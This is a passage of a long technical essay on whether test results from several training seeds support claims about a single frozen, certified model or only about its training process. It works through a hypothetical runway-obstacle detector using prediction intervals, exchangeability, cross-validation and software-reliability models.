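# Whether Multi-Seed Evidence Supports Claims about the Deployed Model or Only about the Training Process

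## One deployed model and the training process behind it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Running the same training program twice on the same examples produces two different models if the random seed, the number that starts the program's random generator, is different. Developers therefore often train several models and report how much the results vary. But a regulator approving a landing aid or a hospital buying a diagnostic tool deals with a single model with fixed weights. How far results from several models support a claim about the one in use depends partly on statistics and partly on what certification standards accept as evidence.

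### What a seed changes

Training starts from a network whose weights are random numbers. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes how wrong the network's outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with new batches, often for millions of steps. The order of the examples is also random, and many training recipes add more randomness, for instance by cropping images at random or switching off random parts of the network at each step.

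A computer produces these random numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from one number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so a developer can in principle repeat a run exactly. A different seed gives different initial weights and a different order of examples, and nobody can know beforehand whether the resulting model will be better or worse.

The differences between runs persist because each training step starts from the weights the previous step left. A large network also has many weight settings that fit the training examples about equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on where it started. Only differences in the outputs matter, and some differences in the weights don't affect them. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes the stored weights but none of the outputs.

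The training process is everything that stays the same when the seed changes: the data, the architecture, the settings and the code. Models from one training process that differ only in their seeds are sibling models, and the variation of a score among them is the seed spread. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, 25 times. Each run started with new random weights, used a new shuffle of the training text and lasted two million steps. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Because training takes this much computation, most people work with a single copy that somebody else has released.

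### Freezing one model and certifying it

Freezing a model means stopping training and storing the weights. The seed has no effect after that. A frozen model's error rate under given operating conditions is one fixed number, even if nobody knows that number exactly. Retraining with other seeds produces other models with their own error rates, but it doesn't change the frozen model's error rate.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product, in a stated configuration, meets the applicable requirements. Developers in several industries support their applications for certification with a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), following the British defence standard Def Stan 00-056, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The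 system is a particular thing with a particular use, and for a neural network it includes one set of weights.

Aviation regulators treat frozen models separately from models that keep learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, limits its concept paper on machine learning to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in service. The FAA, its American counterpart, separates learned (static) from learning (dynamic) AI in its safety roadmap and wants a distinct assurance method for each. According to the passage of the roadmap that Urban Air Mobility News quotes, a learned system can be assured during design and validation, then accepted, and then monitored in service. EASA's concept paper is early guidance, and the formal rules are not yet complete. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial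 Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes EASA's proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness as the first of two steps, with the second planned for 2026.

The concept paper's term for the work EASA expects before approval, "learning assurance", also bears on the seeds. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process such that the resulting component meets its requirements and generalises well enough. Under this definition, work on the training process counts for its effect on the component. A 2026 EASA paper on its approach to AI gives a reason for wanting assurance of both the process and the component. Requirements for a conventional system flow down from the whole to its parts, whereas learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully in that way and may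 be sensitive to model updates. Engineers can't trace one weight among millions to a requirement, as they can a line of ordinary code.

### Claims about a model and claims about its training process

Sellam and colleagues built their family of BERTs because most published findings rested on a small number of released checkpoints (saved sets of weights). Such findings apply to the "artifact", the particular instance that the experimenter tested, but it is often unclear whether they also hold for the "procedure", which includes the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function. Sellam and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who measures a gender bias of 0.35 in one checkpoint, applies a remedy and measures 0.25, then trains a new model from scratch with the same remedy and measures 0.30. These three numbers are not enough to tell how much of the change came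 from the remedy and how much from the seed.

Their notation makes the difference exact. Let L(s) be the expected performance, over all data of the relevant kind, of the model that comes from seed s. A claim about a frozen model is a claim about L(s) for the one seed behind that model. To summarise the procedure, Sellam and colleagues take the average over all the seeds that one might have drawn:

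θ = E[L(S)]

A claim about the training process may concern θ or some other feature of L(s) across seeds, such as the share of seeds that lead to an unacceptable model. The deployed model may be one of the poor ones even when θ is excellent, and a mediocre process sometimes yields a good model.

The distinction between a model and the process that trains it is older than modern deep learning. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) divides the statistical questions of machine learning into nine. Four concern classifiers, the finished functions that assign an input to a class, and four concern learning algorithms, which construct classifiers from examples. Each group of four covers estimating accuracy and choosing between two candidates, with either plentiful or scarce data. The ninth question is which of two algorithms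 will do better across new application domains.

He explained the distinction with two products. A medical company trains a blood-cell classifier once, builds it into an instrument and sells the instrument, so it wants to know how accurate that particular classifier is. A company that sells an email program ships a learning algorithm that builds a different junk filter from each user's mail. The algorithm is the right thing to study in this case, because no single filter represents the product. A frozen detector in an aircraft is like the blood-cell classifier.

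When data are plentiful, Dietterich's answer to a question like the blood-cell one is to set some data aside, test the classifier on them, and compute a confidence interval for its accuracy. This works however the classifier was produced, even if it came from interviewing an expert. When data are too scarce for a separate test set, there is no direct way to answer the question. He described a common workaround, which is to estimate how accurate the learning algorithm's classifiers are when it trains on other samples of about the same size, and to use that estimate as a prediction for the classifier in hand.

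*The MultiBERTs* cautions against drawing conclusions about a training procedure from one trained model. Dietterich's workaround relies on the opposite inference, from the procedure to one model, as does any argument that a deployed model is safe because models trained the same way with other seeds did well. He presented the workaround as a substitute for a test that nobody can run, whereas a developer with a frozen model and fresh test data can test that model directly.

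Dietterich listed four sources of random variation: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm (such as a neural network's random starting weights) and errors in the labels. He wrote that a tester has to run the algorithm several times to capture the second and third. A seed experiment repeats the runs on the same training data, so it captures only the randomness inside the algorithm. The spread across ten seeds doesn't show how the models would have differed if the developer had collected other data.

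The choice of claim also decides which errors belong in the calculation. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied papers in medical imaging that declare one method better than another. The usual standard error of the difference between two scores shrinks as the number of test images n grows. They added the variance that each method's seeds contribute:

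SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·s_A·s_B·r) / n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores from image to image, r is the correlation between the two, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. The first part shrinks toward zero as the number of images n grows, but the second does not depend on n. In simulations with δ set to one percentage point, claims resting on a difference of about one point were highly likely to be false whatever the size of the test set. That value of δ came from repeated-training studies on datasets of a few hundred cases, and variability is expected to be lower on larger ones. For a buyer who only wants to know which of two frozen models is better, the δ terms drop out, and a large enough test set will settle the question.

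### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines which one the process returns.

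D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model, in which the number of infected people depends on a transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and another with β = 0.6 and D = 2 both grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, and their early curves coincide. Yet the first peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. When the researchers fitted the model to early data by gradually adjusting its parameters, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, which plays the same role as a neural network's random initial weights.

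Neural networks show the same pattern. Across the 25 BERTs that Sellam and colleagues trained with different seeds, accuracy at matching pronouns to people barely changed, while a measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data are misleading. In one example they cite, a skin lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that predicts as well as possible on such data will use the ink, so two identically trained models should share the defect, and testing either would reveal it. Under underspecification, one model may have a defect that the other lacks. In a simplified network that they could analyse mathematically, two models with independent random weights had indistinguishable error on ordinary data. Yet for each model, a small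 shift in the inputs roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's. The shift was deliberately constructed as a worst case, so the result proves that one model can have a weakness the other lacks, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in deployment.

Sanchez and colleagues use "underspecification" for any variation in a model's score across seeds, including on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues use the term a little more strictly, for models that score about the same on the ordinary test set across seeds but differ elsewhere.

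### A detector trained ten times

Suppose a company wants to sell a detector that finds obstacles on a runway in camera images. It trains the network ten times, changing only the seed. It then tests each copy on a different set of 10,000 images, all of which contain an obstacle. The sets don't overlap, and no copy trained on any of the images. The miss rate is the share of images in which a copy fails to report the obstacle. Across the ten copies, the mean miss rate is 1.0% and the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. The requirement is a miss rate of at most 1.5%, which is one and two-thirds standard deviations above the mean. The company puts the ten scores and their spread in a variance report. Whether that report would count as process assurance under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, is a separate question from what it proves about the detector.

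The requirement applies to the long-run miss rate of the copy inside the product, on images like those in the tests. A score on 10,000 images only estimates that rate. Since each copy was tested on different images, the 0.3 points reflect both real differences between the copies and luck in which images each one got. All the images also come from the same source as the training data, so two copies that both score 1.0% might still behave quite differently in fog.

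The company can now do one of three things.

In case A, the developer picks one of the ten copies at random and deploys it. That copy has its own test score, and the other nine scores belong to models that will never be deployed. Do those nine scores add any evidence about the deployed copy beyond its own test result?

In case B the company trains an eleventh copy of the detector with a new seed and ships it without testing it. The company might have lost the stored weights, or rebuilt the product for release and seen no reason to repeat the tests. Can the first ten copies' test results stand in for a test of the eleventh, and what is the chance that the eleventh misses more than 1.5%?

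In case C, the company ships the copy with the lowest miss rate of the ten. Like the copy in case A, it has its own result on 10,000 images, but the company chose it because of that result. Is the result still a fair estimate of this copy's long-run miss rate, and do the mean and spread of all ten describe a copy chosen for being the best?

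## What statistics from several training runs estimate

The detector company has ten scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Whether these help with cases A, B and C depends on which unknown quantity each one estimates and how much chance in the testing has shifted it.

### The error of one model and the average over its siblings

For the runway detector, L(s) is the long-run miss rate of the copy trained from seed s, and θ is the average of L(s) across the seeds the training process could use. Testing one copy estimates that copy's L(s), and the mean of the ten scores estimates θ.

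Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, draw the same distinction between evaluating a fitted model (EvaluateModel) and evaluating the algorithm that produced it (EvaluateAlg). They remark that researchers often claim that a method performs well on a problem, which is a claim about the algorithm, but support it with a test of one fitted model.

Their average covers more than θ because it also lets the training data change. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, average over still more, including the search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that a developer tunes before the final run). To measure how much each source of randomness inside training matters, they retrained a model 200 times per source on five tasks, varying only that source. Resampling the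 training data caused the most variance in the scores. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the examples had an effect similar to that of the weights. In a separate experiment, hyperparameter searches added, on average, about as much variance as the initial weights.

The detector's 0.3-point spread is the right kind for predicting how an eleventh copy trained on the same images with the same settings would score, but it probably understates how much results would vary if the company trained on newly collected images.

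### Splitting the variance of the scores

A score on a finite test set differs from L(s) because of which inputs happened to be in the test. The law of total variance, which *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) applies to repeated training, separates that luck from real differences between models:

variance of scores = variance of L(s) across seeds + average variance of the test noise

If a copy misses a share p of images and the test contains n independent images, the noise has variance p(1 − p)/n. For p = 1% and n = 10,000, this gives a standard deviation of 0.0995 percentage points. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so their variance is 0.09. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.0099 leaves 0.0801, or a standard deviation of 0.283 points between the copies' true miss rates. About 89% of the variance in the company's report therefore comes from real differences between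 the copies.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of that spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.21 to 0.55 points. The noise formula also assumes that misses on different images are independent. Bouthillier and colleagues found that it matched the variation they observed on three classification tasks, but they warn that correlated errors make the noise larger. Ten thousand frames from fifty landings contain much less information than ten thousand frames that each come from a different landing, because a copy that misses an obstacle in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

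Some recent papers report both the variation between training runs and the variation in measuring a single model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems for three models that differ only in their training seeds. Drawing fresh answers from one fixed model typically moved the score by only about 0.006 on the larger test suites. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), which trained an image generator with 25 seeds, retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed model. Drawing ten times as many images from one run would cut that run's sampling variation by a factor of about 3.2 but would not change the differences between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark at 3.4 points and the variation between training runs at roughly twice that.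 An error bar from repeated tests of one model therefore does not show how much the score would vary across training runs.

The company gave every copy its own images, but most benchmarks use one fixed test set, and sharing a test set adds a kind of error that more seeds can't reduce. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates the parts in an experiment with simulated agents that search small grid-like maps for a red ball. The 60 training runs covered two network designs with 30 seeds each. The trained agents played 64 test maps, and Reveron-Fonseca replayed every one of them three more times. For an average over n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r replays, the variance is

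σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×map/(n_s·n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s·n_m·n_r) + σ²_map/n_m

The seed term covers real differences between sibling models. The seed×map term arises because one sibling finds certain maps easier than another does, and the noise term arises because the agents choose their actions partly at random. The map term covers differences in difficulty that affect every agent. The number of seeds n_s appears in every term except the map term. If the test happens to contain many easy maps, all the siblings score too high, and averaging over more siblings doesn't help.

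Reveron-Fonseca counts the map term only in claims about new maps, because it cancels when two designs play the same maps. A claim about a deployed detector is always about new images, so the image term must be counted. Suppose the ten copies had shared one set of 10,000 images, and half of the noise variance in each score came from images that are hard for every copy. Averaging over seeds would shrink the other half, but the shared half, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, would remain however many seeds were used. The spread across seeds would not show it, because it moves all the scores in the same direction.

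This matches the formula of Sanchez and colleagues, in which adding test images does not change the seed terms. A study that compares two training processes on new data needs more seeds and more images.

How much of the variance is evaluation noise also depends on how a study summarises its results. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten seeds per design would detect a gap of ten percentage points in final success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the verdict's variance was evaluation noise. A variance report that gives only the number of copies that passed the 1.5% limit has the same weakness, because a copy with a true miss rate of 1.45% would fail a test on 10,000 images about a third of the time.

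### Three intervals for the runway detector

The 95% confidence interval for the process average is

1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.3/√10

or about 0.79% to 1.21%. The factor 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the rough estimate of the spread that ten scores provide. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it computed this way would contain θ. The whole interval lies below the limit of 1.5%, so the evidence that the process meets the requirement on average is good.

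In case B, the company ships an eleventh copy that it has not tested. That copy is a single draw from the process, so its score varies by the full seed spread, however accurately the company knows the average. The right tool is a prediction interval, which has a stated chance of containing one future observation. It combines the spread of the new copy with the uncertainty about the mean:

1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.3 × √(1 + 1/10)

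This gives an interval of about 0.29% to 1.71% for the eleventh copy's score on 10,000 new images. The upper end is above 1.5%, so the ten siblings' scores don't show at the 95% level that the eleventh copy meets the requirement. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the eleventh would score above 1.5% is about 7%. The interval for the copy's long-run miss rate is slightly narrower, roughly 0.32% to 1.68%, because that rate contains no test noise.

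Training more copies doesn't solve this problem. If the company trained 100 copies and found the same mean and spread, the interval for the process average would narrow to about 0.94% to 1.06%. The prediction interval would still run from about 0.40% to 1.60%, because the extra copies would make the estimate of the spread more accurate without reducing the spread itself. To claim that an untested copy meets the limit, the company needs a process with a lower average or a smaller spread.

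In case A the shipped copy has a score of its own. Suppose it missed 100 of its 10,000 images. The calculation needs only that result:

1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.0995

or about 0.8% to 1.2%. This is the binomial interval that Dietterich recommended for a classifier with a separate test set. The seed spread doesn't enter it, because the copy has one set of weights and one miss rate. The other nine scores can add something only through an argument that siblings tend to resemble one another, and software reliability theory has worked out when pooling of that kind is sound.

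| Quantity | 95% interval | What narrows the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate of the process | 0.79% to 1.21% | More seeds |
| Score of an untested eleventh copy | 0.29% to 1.71% | A process with less spread; more seeds help only a little |
| Miss rate of a copy with 100 misses in 10,000 images | 0.8% to 1.2% | More test images |

The intervals for the process average and for the tested copy are almost the same only by coincidence. The seed spread divided by √10 is 0.095 points, and the test noise for 10,000 images is 0.0995 points. A copy with a true miss rate of 1.6% is quite compatible with a process average between 0.79% and 1.21%, since it lies only about two standard deviations above the mean. But it is hardly compatible with 100 misses in 10,000 images, because such a copy would miss about 160 on average, and 100 would be almost five standard deviations too low. A regulator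 who read the interval for the process average as if it described the shipped copy would therefore have no protection against a copy that is much worse than average.

### An untested copy without the bell curve

The 7% in case B depends on assuming a normal distribution, and ten scores can't confirm the shape of its tail. A weaker assumption, exchangeability, also gives an answer. Models are exchangeable if nothing known in advance marks one as better or worse than the others. Formally, the joint distribution of their error rates is the same whatever order the models are listed in. Copies trained with independent random seeds are exchangeable as long as everything else stays fixed.

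Suppose we test M copies of a model and leave one more untested. Before any testing, each of the M + 1 copies is equally likely to be the worst, so the untested copy is the worst with probability 1/(M + 1). If ties are possible, the probability that it is strictly worse than all the others is lower. This result doesn't require assuming a normal distribution or estimating the spread.

If the company tests ten siblings and uses the worst of their miss rates as a limit for the eleventh copy, it will be wrong 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. With the detector's mean and spread, the worst of the ten miss rates would be about 1.46% on average, just inside the requirement. Reducing the chance of being wrong from 9% to 1% takes 99 tested siblings. For a model like BERT, at about four and a half days per run, 99 runs one after another would take more than a year on the same sixteen chips.

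The bound limits how often the untested copy is the worst, but not how much worse it might be. The 9% is also a frequency over repetitions of training eleven copies and testing ten. Once the ten scores are in, the chance that one particular eleventh copy is the worst may be higher or lower. For example, if the ten were an unusually good batch, the eleventh is more likely to be worse than all of them.

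The condition can also fail in ordinary engineering work. In case B, the company may have rebuilt the detector for release with a newer version of its training software, in which case the eleventh copy differs from the others in more than its seed. If the company dropped two failed runs before writing its variance report, the ten reported copies are a selected group, and a fresh copy has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being worse than all of them.

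### Shipping the best of ten

In case C the company ships the copy with the lowest score. For ten draws from a bell curve, the lowest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best copy's expected score is

1.0 − 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.54%

A very low score usually has two causes, a good model and a lucky test. The luck won't repeat on new images, so the copy's long-run miss rate is on average closer to the mean than its score was. This is regression to the mean. How far the estimate moves back depends on how much of the variance is noise. Real differences account for 89% of the variance here, so 89% of the copy's apparent advantage should persist:

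1.0 − 0.89 × 0.46 = 0.59%

The score makes the copy look about 0.05 points better than it is, which is half the standard deviation of the test noise. The error is small because each test was large. If the company had used only 1,000 images per copy, test noise would have made up more than half of the variance. The best of ten would then score about 0.35% on average, with a true miss rate of about 0.71%, so its score would suggest half as many misses as it really makes. (The bell curve is a crude approximation for a score that comes from three or four misses.)

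Selection also means the ten copies are no longer exchangeable. Before the tests, nothing distinguished them. Once the company has picked the copy with the lowest score, the fact that it was picked is evidence about its miss rate, and the mean and spread of the ten no longer describe it. Its expected miss rate is well below the process average, so the mean of the ten overestimates it, while its own score underestimates it.

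Testing the chosen copy again on images that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate of its miss rate, and the binomial interval applies again. Statisticians have also proposed corrections for the bias when no new data exist. A company that retrains until a copy passes its test has the same selection bias as one that picks the best of ten, and its variance report should include the copies that failed. The copy that scores best on ordinary images may not be the best on difficult ones, and repeated-training studies have measured how well such rankings agree.

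### Cross-validation and the model in hand

Developers without enough data for a separate test set often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train a model on nine of them, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. They then train a final model on all the data and report the average of the ten error rates as its error. This resembles a seed experiment, because the figure comes from models that nobody will deploy.

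Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, asked what cross-validation estimates. They write X for the input features in the training data and Y for the outcomes. Err_XY is the expected error on a new data point for the model trained on that X and Y. Err is the average of Err_XY over all training sets of the same size that the developer might have collected.

Their Theorem 1 concerns linear regression fitted by minimising the sum of squared errors (ordinary least squares). It assumes that the true relation is linear and that the noise in the outcomes is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. Under these conditions, for given X, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of Err_XY, so an unusually low estimate is not evidence that the fitted model is unusually good.

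Given X, Err_XY depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, because they determine every prediction the model makes. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted values. Adding any linear function of the inputs to the outcomes shifts each fold's fitted model by the same function, so every prediction error stays the same. Subtracting the fitted function from the outcomes therefore leaves the estimate unchanged, and only the residuals remain. By a classical result, the residuals in this linear model are independent of the fitted coefficients, so the estimate and the true error are independent too.

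Bates and colleagues restate the result using two developers who have the same inputs X but separately collected outcomes. Both developers' cross-validation figures estimate an average error over models, and the second developer's figure is exactly as good as the first's for estimating the error of the first developer's model.

The usual confidence intervals around the estimate are also too narrow, because their formula treats the errors in different folds as independent. Those errors are correlated, since every observation is used for both training and testing. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a sparse logistic regression (a classifier that sets most of its coefficients to zero) to 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times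 as wide.

Their remedy, nested cross-validation, compares an estimate from part of the data with the score on a held-out fold. Because that fold is finite, the comparison first gives a prediction interval for the fold's score. Subtracting the fold's test noise turns it into a confidence interval for the true error, much as subtracting 0.0099 from 0.09 gave the variance of the detector copies' true miss rates. The method needs about a thousand times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, too many for large neural networks.

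The main point also applies to seeds. If the seeds are independent, the scores of nine runs help to estimate θ, but they don't show whether the tenth run's score is above or below it. Just as the folds are correlated, ten scores from one shared test set are not ten independent pieces of evidence about new images.

The parallel is limited because Bates and colleagues vary the training data, whereas a seed experiment holds the data fixed. Ordinary least squares also has a single best solution and needs no seed. Their proof covers only linear regression without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), so it doesn't apply to neural networks. They found that with a penalty, the cross-validation estimate correlated weakly with the error of the particular fitted model, and simulations with logistic regression also showed a small correlation.

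One of Bates and colleagues' smaller results comes close to case B. Some developers test a model trained on part of the data, then retrain on all of it and ship the new model. In the linear setting, the standard error from the test is too small for the retrained model, because retraining adds variation that the test did not measure. Bates and colleagues judge the shortfall too slight to be a major worry in practice. If the developer ships the tested model instead, the ordinary held-out interval is valid.

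*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) defines the same two quantities for almost any performance measure, in a medical setting. It notes that a physician will treat a positive result differently if 20% of such results are correct than if 1% are. However, its interval is for the average performance of models trained on all possible datasets of the same size, so a hospital that buys one of these models needs a separate test to learn how accurate that model is.

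An average over training sets is also hard to certify. Luo and Barber considered tests that may run a training algorithm as often as they like but can't inspect how it works, and that must remain valid for every algorithm and every data distribution. They proved an upper limit on the power of such a test, which is the chance that it certifies an algorithm that really does meet the required error rate. The limit depends on the ratio of all the available data N to the size n of one training set. For a test with a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a bad algorithm and a required miss rate of 1.5%, even an algorithm that never errs faces a limit of about

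0.05 × (1 + 0.015/0.985)^(N/n)

If the company trains on 80% of its data, N/n is 1.25 and the power is at most about 5.1%, hardly better than chance. To reach 80% power, the company would need more than 180 times as much data as one training run uses. Testing one fitted model needs only a reasonable number of held-out examples.

Luo and Barber show that even if small changes in the training data have only small effects, the limit still applies unless the algorithm is so stable that any two training sets would produce models with nearly the same error. In that case, testing one model shows how both the model and the process perform. The detector's average over seeds isn't subject to this limit because the company holds the training data fixed and can run as many new seeds as it can pay for, each giving a new observation of the process. But results from the ten seeds can't establish how the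 process would perform on new training data.

### Inputs that the tests did not sample

Every interval for the detector assumes that the images it processes in use resemble the test images. Reveron-Fonseca's map term accounts for random variation between maps, but only maps from the same generator. More seeds or more images from the company's existing source would narrow the intervals but would not account for conditions missing from that source.

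Suppose 5% of the images in service show fog, and none of the test images did. Two sibling copies both miss 1.0% of clear images, but in fog one misses 2% and the other 15%. Their miss rates in service are about 1.05% and 1.7%, so the second copy fails the requirement. On the clear test images, either copy would have a binomial interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, and both would lie near the middle of the company's seed spread. The 1/(M + 1) bound also holds in fog, because the copies remain exchangeable there, but the company can't attach a miss rate to it until it has tested the ten siblings in fog. Because a training process may be underspecified, neither a small seed spread nor a precise test result on clear images rules out such a difference.

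## When test results for one program count for another

Researchers in software reliability, the field that estimates how often programs fail, have asked since the 1980s how much a company's earlier programs reveal about its next one. Some of their models treat a program as a random draw from all the programs that one development process could have produced, just as a trained network is one of many that different seeds could have produced. These models also help with the question, left open in case A, of how much evidence the scores of nine siblings add to the deployed copy's own test.

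### Programs as random draws

Some safety-critical systems run several programs at once, written by separate teams to the same specification, and follow the majority output, so a mistake by one team does no harm. The benefit depends on how often the programs fail together, and *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a model for calculating this.

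Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programmers who could write to the specification, so that choosing a team at random means drawing a program at random. Each program gives wrong outputs on some set of inputs, and its failure probability is the chance that an input in service falls in that set. For each input x, let d(x) be the share of programs in the population that fail on x, so that d(x) = 0.2 means one program in five fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee called d(x) the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty function.

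The average failure probability of the population is E[d(X)], where X is an input drawn at random from those that occur in service. A particular program may do better or worse than this average. Eckhardt and Lee compare the difference to one in hardware, where engineers want to know the reliability of a particular device but usually predict it from tests on other devices of its type. For the runway detector, L(s) corresponds to the particular device and θ to the population average.

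When two teams work independently, both programs fail on input x with probability d(x)². Over all inputs, they fail together with probability

E[d(X)²] = E[d(X)]² + Var(d(X))

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if they fail independently. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, even programs written by teams that have never met will tend to fail on the same inputs. With the detector's average miss rate of 1%, two copies would both miss 1 image in 10,000 if every image were equally hard, but 20 in 10,000 if all the misses fell on 5% of the images and each copy missed a fifth of those.

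Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different development processes, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions replaces the variance, and it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other.

The difficulty function was an abstract idea until 2004, when researchers estimated one from more than six thousand programs written to a single specification. They worked out which inputs each program failed on and combined the results. Several different programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. The estimated function was still fairly flat, so two programs from this population would fail together about as often as if their failures were independent. The specification was relatively simple, and the result may not hold for harder tasks.

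### From programmers to seeds

Seeds fit the assumptions of this model better than programmers do. Eckhardt and Lee assume that every program is a random draw, and they concede that real studies will seldom meet this condition strictly. No company can sample teams at random from all the teams that could have done the work, and few can pay for more than a handful. Training with random seeds does produce random draws, and a company can make as many as its computers can handle.

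But sibling models are a much narrower population. Programmers choose different algorithms and read the specification differently, whereas sibling models share everything except the seed, including any gap in the training data. If no training image shows an obstacle smaller than a suitcase, all ten detectors may well miss a dropped wrench. In that case d(x) is close to one for that image, and a small spread across seeds would not reveal the problem.

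To estimate the difficulty function d(x), the company would have to show every copy the same images and count how many copies miss each one. In the running example each copy had its own images, so the company can't tell whether two copies miss the same obstacles. Miss rates don't show this either, because two copies can each miss 1% of images without missing any of the same ones. The seed spread shows how well one copy's miss rate predicts another's, while d(x) shows how much their misses overlap.

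### How many test images the siblings are worth

An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine the siblings' scores with the deployed copy's own test. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the copy's miss rate before anyone has tested the copy. If the copy was picked at random, its siblings' miss rates are a natural source for this prior. The assessor then uses the copy's test results to update the prior into a posterior distribution.

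*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes how the nuclear industry has used models of this kind. Assessors use failure data from earlier systems to judge how good their common development process is, and the result becomes the prior for the next system. The paper identifies two weaknesses: the assessor must first quantify a belief about the process, and the earlier systems must closely resemble the new one. Nominally identical systems in identical environments meet the second requirement, but it is hard to show that most software does. Sibling models put to the same use come close to meeting it.

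A convenient prior for an error rate is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). If the copy then misses k of n test images, the posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore has the same effect as a test on a + b images in which the copy missed a of them. For a prior with mean m and variance v,

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1

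The detector's siblings have a mean miss rate of 1%, and their true miss rates have a standard deviation of 0.283 points:

0.01 × 0.99 / 0.00283² − 1 ≈ 1,235

The siblings are thus worth about 1,235 test images, although the company used 100,000 images to test the ten copies. (Strictly, the prior for one of the ten should come from the other nine, but the difference is small.)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the siblings' mean and the copy's own score. After n test images of the deployed copy, the siblings' share of the weight is 1,235/(1,235 + n), which is 71% for 500 images and 11% for 10,000. Suppose the copy misses 2% of its test images, above the 1.5% limit. After 500 images the estimate is about 1.3%, and the copy seems to meet the requirement. After 10,000 images the estimate is 1.9%, and the copy clearly fails. A company that relies on siblings to reduce testing is therefore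 most likely to overlook a copy that is worse than the rest.

For the copy in case A, which missed 100 of its 10,000 images, the siblings don't change the estimate, because their mean is also 1.0%. They narrow the interval by about 6%, from 0.80–1.20% to roughly 0.82–1.18%.

Other spreads give very different values:

| Mean miss rate | Standard deviation between copies | Worth in test images | Weight against 500 tests | Weight against 10,000 tests |
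|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 9,899 | 95% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.283 points | 1,235 | 71% | 11% |
| 1% | 1 point | 98 | 16% | 1% |
| 20% | 10 points | 15 | 3% | 0.1% |

The last row could describe the detector in fog, if its copies missed a fifth of the images on average but their miss rates varied widely. A developer would then learn as much from testing the deployed copy on 15 foggy images as from any number of tests on the other copies. The more the copies differ, the more the choice of seed matters, and the less a developer can learn about any one copy by testing the others.

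Training more siblings doesn't raise these values, because it doesn't reduce the spread. The values are also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the detector's spread corresponds to values from about 340 to 3,000 images.

### Reasoning from the worst case

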